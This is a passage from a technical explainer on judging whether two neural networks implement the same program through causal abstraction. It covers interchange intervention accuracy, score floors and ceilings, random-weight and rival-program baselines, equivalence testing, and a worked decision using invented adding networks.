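Sun and Toneva support the algorithm with theorems that relate similar activations to equivalent programs. In these theorems, they use a quantity they call interpretive compression, the greatest distance between any two networks that implement a given program. It measures how much the program leaves out. If the program describes every detail of a network and only one alignment map is allowed, only one network implements it and the compression is zero. The model with no intermediate variable is the other extreme, because every accurate network implements it. Model A lies in between, since its implementations include the left-sum, separate-digit and squared-sum networks.

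The distance between two programs is the greatest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other. This distance is at most the sum of the two programs' compressions, the distance between the two networks' activations, and some allowances for error. Even if the activations are identical, this upper bound is no smaller than the sum of the two compressions. Similar activations are therefore good evidence of equivalent programs only when the programs are detailed. With programs as abstract as A and B, similar activations could occur whether or not the programs are equivalent.

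The lower bound means that if the activations differ by more than the allowances for error, the programs must differ too. The minimum difference between the programs is smaller if slight changes to a network can cause large changes in its activations.

One of the allowances limits how useful both bounds are. It depends on how well a linear map can recover each layer's activations from the network's output, and the output from the activations. In the left-sum network, the inputs (1,2,3) and (3,3,0) have the same total, but the hidden layer holds (3,3) for one and (6,0) for the other, so no map can recover its activations from the output. This makes the allowance large and the bounds loose. If linear recovery worked well in both directions at every layer, two networks with the same outputs would have nearly the same activations up to a linear map, whichever programs they ran, so the bounds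 tend to be loosest at the layers that reveal a network's method.

Sun and Toneva also prove that a researcher must fix the level of detail in advance. Otherwise any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent, because both match the model with no intermediate variable. Unrestricted maps have a similar effect even at the finest level of detail. If each network has one unused variable, a map can encode the rest of the other network's internal state in that variable, and the two networks become translations of each other.

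Congruity avoids such maps by using only linear ones, but the researcher must still choose the level at which to compare programs. Sun and Toneva say that this level depends wholly on which alterations the researcher makes. Altering only a few unused heads gives a more detailed comparison than altering everything that model A leaves out.

Choosing the alterations also requires some knowledge of each network's circuit. The researcher needs to know which components are unimportant, but doesn't need a minimal circuit, which would be very hard to find. Testing components one at a time can mislead, as it would with the network that stores three copies of a digit.

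### When the verdicts disagree

The invented adding networks show how the methods can come apart. In the table, all transfers use scaled rotations.

| Networks compared | Both match model A? | Does P transfer in all directions? | Can linear maps turn each layer into the other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-sum and separate-digit | yes | yes | no |
| Left-sum and squared-sum | yes | no | no |
| Left-sum and a rotated copy | yes | yes | yes |

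When both networks match the shared model but a value doesn't transfer between them, they can still be judged equivalent under that model if the matches are good and the variable means the same thing in both. In that case, the networks probably store the variable differently. The failed transfer still matters to anyone who wants to apply a change that works in one network to the other. It is also a reason to recheck whether each network distinguishes all of the variable's values, which a Modulo network might not do. The limit of $e_1 + e_2$ on disagreement doesn't apply to these transfers, because it covers only swaps within each network.

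When both networks match the same high-level model but get a low Congruity score, the researcher needs to find out how they differ. The left-sum and separate-digit networks would differ in a digit that only one of them keeps. That difference should overturn a claim that the networks are alike in detail, or that both can be retrained for x − y + z, but not the claim that both respond to changes in P as model A predicts. A low score alone doesn't show which claim is in doubt, since the squared-sum network would also get one.

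Direct comparison is most useful when neither network matches the shared model. The GRUs that saw one token for both items and responses scored only 0.37 for the running count with rotations. Two such networks would fail the five-step procedure but might still share a method that nobody has written down as a program. If their internal states transferred well in all four directions, the low scores would be evidence that the program describes both networks poorly, not that the networks differ.

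A successful transfer does not rule out the false variables of the previous section. One example uses two copies of the language model with the added gender neuron. Transferring the coordinate halfway between gender and number from "the woman next to the counter" in one copy into "the man next to the counter" in the other makes the verb plural, just as a swap within one copy does. This works in all four directions, although neither copy uses gender to choose its verbs. Transfers are also more likely to push a network outside its normal range, because the receiving network may never produce the inserted value itself. For example, the 81 inserted into the left-sum network went into a neuron that never exceeds 18 on real inputs.

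## What score should count as a match?

The last of the five steps is to declare a match if both scores are high, but the procedure doesn't define "high", and researchers have used the word for very different scores. A justified cut-off depends on how high a network could score without matching the program, how high it could score given its ordinary mistakes, and how much disagreement between the two networks would matter.

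### Scores that researchers have called high

Geiger and colleagues, who introduced DAS in 2023, treat an IIA of 100% as a perfect abstraction and set no pass mark below that. They judge lower scores by comparing several programs, whose scores can be close. BERT scored 100% for a program about whether one word entails another and 96% for a program that stores only the first of the two words.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, accepted lower scores. They studied Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates each variable needs. The model read a price range and an amount, and had to answer yes if the amount was within the range. Two programs that compare the amount with the ends of the range scored 0.90 and 0.86, and the researchers called both highly accurate. A program that starts from the midpoint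 of the range scored 0.70, and one that passes the whole range on as a single variable scored 0.72. They called both of these inaccurate.

*MIB* (2025), a public benchmark for interpretability methods, sets no pass mark and describes its results in words. With DAS, Llama 3.1 scored 65% at its best layer for the carry in two-digit addition, which the paper calls faint signs of success. Gemma 2 scored 67% at its best layer for the country that a city belongs to, which the paper counts as evidence that one can locate the variable. The benchmark also reports an average over layers. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, Qwen 2.5 scored 100% at its best layer and 78% on average, so it would pass or fail a 90% cut-off depending on which figure one uses.

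The meaning of a score also depends on the map class. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods did substantially better at locating variables in a later competition on the same benchmark. A cut-off that is hard to reach with rotations may be easy to reach with non-linear methods.

Work from 2026 gives further reason to distrust a single number. All nine false carry programs in *Parasite Features* would have passed a 95% cut-off. In their study of simulated systems, Méloux and colleagues set cut-offs of at most 0.10 error for a correct explanation and at least 0.15 for a wrong one, on a scale from 0 to 1. But they chose these numbers after seeing the errors for systems whose correct explanations they knew, and they wrote the translation between levels by hand. Their study therefore doesn't justify using the same cut-offs for a neural network whose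 alignment map was found by a search.

### The floor

A network can get a good score while ignoring every swap. Let $q$ be the share of pairs for which the program's prediction stays the same after the swap. A network that is accurate on ordinary inputs and ignores every swap then has an IIA of $q$. More generally,

$$\text{IIA} = q\,s_{\text{same}} + (1-q)\,s_{\text{change}},$$

where $s_{\text{same}}$ is the success rate on pairs whose prediction stays the same and $s_{\text{change}}$ is the success rate on the others.

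Suppose $q$ is 75% and a network's IIA is 90%. If the swap succeeded on every pair that required no change, those pairs contributed 75 points. The other 15 points came from the 25% of pairs that did require a change, so the swap succeeded on only 60% of them. The IIA could also be 90% if every required change succeeded but the swap disturbed some answers it should have left alone. Researchers should therefore report separate success rates for pairs that require a change and pairs that don't.

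The two similar scores from *MIB* have different floors, where the floor is the score for ignoring every swap. In the city test, half of the pairs should change the answer, so the floor is about 50%. As *MIB* describes the carry test, half of the pairs always require a change and the rest require one about half the time, so the floor is only about 25%. Llama's 65% for the carry is therefore further above its floor than Gemma's 67% for the country, although *MIB* describes the carry result as the weaker one.

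A network could score above zero in trivial ways: it could ignore the swap, it could give the same answer every time, or a randomly chosen rotation could happen to move the right information. Wu and colleagues tested random rotations on Alpaca and got scores of about 0.50 for the two successful programs and about 0.60 for the two unsuccessful ones. The floor should be the highest score that any such method reaches.

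### The ceiling

A network that makes mistakes on ordinary inputs will usually make them after swaps too. Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly, so it would be unreasonable to expect 100% agreement with a program that never errs. A rescaled score takes both limits into account:

$$\text{rescaled score} = \frac{\text{IIA} - \text{floor}}{\text{task accuracy} - \text{floor}}.$$

Wu and colleagues used this kind of scale to colour their charts. These are the results of applying it to their best scores, using the random-rotation floors.

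| Program | IIA | Floor | Task accuracy | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the lower end | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 114% |
| Compare with both ends | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 103% |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 40% |
| Whole range as one variable | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 48% |

This supports the researchers' verdict much better than the raw scores do, because the gap between the good and bad programs widens from 14–20 points to at least 55. Scores above 100% are possible because a swap sometimes puts a network into a better state than it would have reached on its own. Selection may also contribute, since each IIA in the table is the highest over many layers and positions.

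Another option is to test only inputs that the network gets right, as *MIB* does. This raises the ceiling to about 100%, but the claim then covers only those inputs. Wu and colleagues tested the program that compares the amount with both ends of the range, and found an IIA of 0.88 on inputs that Alpaca got right and 0.71 on inputs that it got wrong. They point out that 0.71 is far above the model's accuracy on the second set, which is zero by construction, and suggest that the model uses the same mechanism there but narrowly misses the right answer.

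That comparison makes 0.71 look more impressive than it is. There are only two possible answers, so if a model gets the base input wrong and the swap should reverse the correct answer, the model matches the program's prediction without changing its output. If half of the swaps should reverse the correct answer, a model that ignored every swap would score 50%. The relevant gap is therefore about 20 points, not 70.

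Comparing two networks requires their raw scores, because the guarantee about agreement depends on those and not on the rescaled scores. Suppose two networks like Alpaca each have an IIA of 0.86. Both have a rescaled score above 100%, but they could disagree on up to 28% of all swaps, the sum of their error rates. The rescaled score is useful for judging whether the program describes each network about as well as the network's mistakes allow.

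### Scores that a search can reach without a match

The floor and ceiling don't account for the freedom of the search. To measure its effect, the researcher has to run the same search where there is nothing to find and see how high it scores.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for such baselines. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and the signal in some of them seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Someone who tries many layers, sizes and random seeds and reports the best IIA risks a similar false positive.

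The paper proposes repeating the entire analysis on versions of the network that can't contain the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. If $m$ out of $B$ copies score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + m}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 copies with random weights reaches the real network's score, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 5%. When the researchers ran this test on probes that detect whether a film review is positive, every layer of BERT did better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For probes that identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

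To apply this to IIA, the researcher has to fit a new map to each copy, using the same map class and trying the same layers, sizes and seeds. This takes a lot of compute for a large model. Wu and colleagues searched one layer of a single untrained model with the same architecture as Alpaca. Its best score was 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. Its maps dropped to 0% in their robustness tests, while a map fitted to Alpaca on one price range scored 0.95 on a different range.

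With RevNet maps, by contrast, untrained Pythia models matched the program perfectly. A trained model could at best tie with them, so its p-value would be 1 whatever its score.

Scoring higher than a network with random weights is a low bar, as the dead salmon paper says. It is especially low when both networks do the task, because the question is then which method they use. A better comparison is an accurate network trained to follow a different program. Sutter and colleagues had such networks in their And-Or experiment. With a 90% cut-off, a test using linear maps would have correctly rejected a match, but one using RevNets would have wrongly accepted it.

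#### Arbitrary targets

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) keep the same network and change the target words. In one of their tasks, a swap should make the model prefer "she" to "he", or the reverse. In the control version, the inputs are the same but the targets are "dog" and "give". These words are unrelated to gender, so any success in the control shows how well the search can force an arbitrary result. The researchers subtract the effect in the control from the effect in the real task and call the difference selectivity.

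Effects are in log odds, averaged over 29 tasks. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, DAS had an effect of 10.7, almost three times the linear probe's 3.7. Subtracting the control score left DAS with a selectivity of 3.3, lower than the probe's 4.2.

The same subtraction works for IIA. The nine false carry programs all scored at least 96.6%, so even a perfect score for the ordinary carry would have a selectivity of at most 3.4 points. The high score is therefore hardly evidence that the model uses a carry, though it doesn't refute that claim.

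#### Rival programs

The researcher should also fit maps for rival high-level models, with the same map class and the same amount of searching. But some alternatives are not real rivals. In Geiger and colleagues' pair-matching task, the program that records only whether the left pair matches is a coarser version of the natural program, so it should fit any network that the natural program fits exactly. As expected, both programs scored 0.99 in a network with 32 neurons per layer.

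In the network with 16 neurons, however, the natural program scored 1.00 and the coarser one 0.90. The rotation that worked for the natural program should also have worked for the coarser one, so the coarser one probably scored lower because the search failed. A gap of 0.10 between two programs can therefore arise for reasons unrelated to the network.

Only programs that make conflicting predictions can count against the shared model. If two such programs pass, raising the cut-off may not separate them. For example, the separate-digit network matches models A and B perfectly. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

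Formal tests of this kind predate the dead salmon paper. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed tests of how well a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is located in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The circuits built into a model by hand had the ideal properties, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

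### Whether the scores track known truth

Even a score that beats every control might fail to distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. Researchers can test this by calculating the score for systems they already understand. Méloux and colleagues assembled ten such systems, including a simulated gas, a population of predators and prey, and the 6502 microprocessor. For each, they wrote a correct high-level model and some incorrect ones, then compared more than thirty measures. Only the measures based on causal abstraction reliably separated the correct models from the incorrect ones.

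IIA did less well in six smaller experiments, each of which tests for one subtle error. It detected two of the six. The errors it missed were these:

- An outside factor that the program leaves out also affects the result.
- The program omits a backup route to the output, which opens only when two supposedly irrelevant parts change.
- The program has the wrong value for an intermediate variable and corrects for it in the next step.
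- The program says that an intermediate variable has no effect on the output when it does.

The first two errors are serious for anyone comparing networks. Swapping the program's own variables doesn't change the parts of the network that the program treats as irrelevant, so it can't show that those parts matter. Méloux and colleagues' own measure detected all six errors, partly because it also changes those parts and checks that the output stays the same. Researchers can add this check to an IIA test by swapping the leftover coordinates of the alignment map.

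The third error matters less. In that experiment, the system doubles its input, while the program triples it and then scales the result down. Activations in a neural network have no natural units, so for most purposes a program that stores $3x$ describes the same method as one that stores $2x$.

The last miss is puzzling because swapping the intermediate variable should change the system's output but not the program's, and IIA measures that difference. One of the successes is also puzzling, because the two programs in that experiment differ only for a value that interchange interventions never insert. The count of two out of six may therefore partly reflect how the researchers implemented IIA.

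The study also doesn't address the main problem for DAS. Méloux and colleagues supplied the correct translation for every system, so their results are evidence that causal scores track the truth when the translation is correct, but don't show that the scores still do so when a search chooses the translation to maximise the score. The researchers also acknowledge that their measure doesn't prevent someone from inventing a translation complicated enough to pass.

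### From the agreement needed to a cut-off

The controls help show that a score is meaningful. How high the score must be depends on how much disagreement between the two networks is acceptable. Two networks with error rates of $e_1$ and $e_2$ on the same swaps disagree on at most $e_1 + e_2$ of them. To guarantee that the networks agree with each other on at least 90% of swaps, their error rates must add up to no more than 10%. If both networks have to meet the same standard, each needs an IIA of at least 95%.

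| Direct agreement to guarantee | IIA needed from each network |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 97.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% |

A common standard is convenient but not necessary. A network with 98% and one with 92% also guarantee 90% agreement.

Someone who can run both networks doesn't need the guarantee, because they can give both the same swaps and count how often the outputs agree. The guarantee is most useful when two labs have published separate scores for the same swaps. Counting agreement doesn't replace testing each network against the shared model, since two networks can agree perfectly while both ignore every swap.

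The cut-off should apply to each variable and each important group of inputs, not only to the average score. Which groups are important is a judgement based on how the network will be used. For a network that adds prices, they might be inputs with large totals or with totals near a spending limit.

Requiring a pass on every test does not increase the risk of accepting a false match, because a variable that falls short would still have to pass its own test by luck for the networks to be accepted, however many other tests there are. The requirement does make true matches harder to establish. Trying several layers and keeping the best increases the risk of accepting a false match, so the researcher should choose the layer on one set of pairs and compute the final score on another.

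### Sampling error and the burden of proof

A score from a sample of swaps is only an estimate, yet researchers usually report IIA as a single number, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Finding no significant difference between two scores does not show that the networks are equivalent. Suppose one network succeeds on 19 of 20 swaps and the other on 16 of 20. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.34, so the difference is not significant. But the observed scores are 95% and 80%, and the sample is too small to tell whether the gap is real. If a non-significant difference counted as equivalence, researchers could make different networks appear equivalent by collecting very little data.

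Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the networks fall short of the standard and accepting a match only if the data make that assumption implausible. With a cut-off of 95%, a network whose true IIA is 95% or lower should have at most a 5% chance of passing. More data makes a true match more likely to pass, and with too little data the test is inconclusive.

Consider 95 successes in 100 swaps and 950 in 1,000. Both are scores of 95%, but they support different conclusions.

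| | 100 swaps | 1,000 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for the true IIA after a score of 95% (one-sided, 95% confidence) | 89.8% | 93.7% |
| Successes needed to show that the true IIA is above 95% | 99 | 962 |
| Chance that a network with a true IIA of 97% gets that many | 19% | 94% |

A score of 95% on either 100 or 1,000 swaps is not enough to show that the network meets a 95% standard. If the network is slightly better than the standard, a test with 1,000 swaps has a good chance of showing that it meets it. A test with 100 swaps would probably not show this, and the researcher should then call the result inconclusive rather than say that the networks differ.

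The test should check whether each network's score reaches the cut-off, or whether direct agreement between the networks reaches its target. Nearly equal scores would not show that the networks are equivalent, because they may fail on different swaps.

These calculations assume that the swaps are independent, which is often false. For example, 32 inputs form 1,024 ordered pairs of base and source, but each input appears in 63 of them, so storing one input badly can lower a network's score by six points. The 1,024 results therefore contain much less information than 1,024 independent results would. The simplest solution is to use each input in only one pair. If there are too few inputs for that, the researcher can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the inputs, along with all the pairs they belong to, and recalculating the score.

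Even then, the interval applies only to one trained network with one fitted map. A claim about GRUs or transformers in general requires several networks of each kind, trained from different random seeds. The number of networks matters more for that claim than the number of swaps.

### A worked decision

In this invented example, networks J and K take three whole numbers from 0 to 99, x, y and z, and output whether their sum is over 150. J is right on 99.6% of inputs and K on 99.1%. K is much smaller, so a lab wants to study K and use it to predict how J will respond when someone changes J's value for x + y. The lab will check each prediction on J before relying on it, and decides that 90% agreement is enough.

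The shared model computes x + y, adds z, and compares the total with 150. The lab allows only rotations and uses separate data to choose the layer and the number of coordinates. Each test uses 1,000 new pairs that share no inputs. In the first three tests, half of the swaps should change the answer, so the floor is 50%. The 90% target requires a true IIA of 95% from each network, so the pass mark is 962 successes in 1,000, or 96.2%.

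| Test | J | K | Direct agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap x + y | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Swap z | 99.0% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Swap x + y when the total is within 10 of 150 | 97.1% | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Swap the leftover coordinates | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The controls for x + y score too low to cast doubt on the match. The best of 20 untrained copies scores 56.1% for J and 57.4% for K. For either network, an arbitrary program that reverses the answer whenever x + y is odd scores at most 60.3%, and the rival program that starts by adding y and z scores at most 70.2%.

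J passes every test. K fails the third, although it would pass if the lab combined all the results into one score. When the total is close to 150, K succeeds on 489 of the 500 swaps that should leave the answer unchanged, but on only 442 of the 500 that should change it. The lab therefore can't claim that K follows the shared model to the required standard near 150.

The lab can still use K to predict J. It has both networks, so it can compare their outputs directly instead of relying on the bound. To show that the true rate of agreement is above 90%, it needs at least 916 matching outputs out of 1,000, and the networks match on 924 in the hardest test. The lab accepts K as a stand-in for J when someone changes x + y, and notes that the match is weakest when totals are close.

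The same results would lead to a different decision if the purpose were different. The margins below are judgements about how serious a mistake would be, and no statistical method can determine them.

| Purpose | Agreement needed | Pass mark for each network | IIA test near 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose which network to study first | 80% | 916 of 1,000 | both pass |
| Predict the effect of a change, then check it | 90% | 962 of 1,000 | K fails |
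| Apply a change to J after testing it only on K | 99% | 999 of 1,000 | both fail |

Even if the lab counted direct agreement, J and K would not match closely enough for the last purpose, which requires at least 996 matching outputs out of 1,000. They don't reach that in any of the four tests. If the lab instead wanted to retrain both networks to judge x − y + z, no pass mark for these swaps would be high enough, because a network can pass them all without representing x and y separately.
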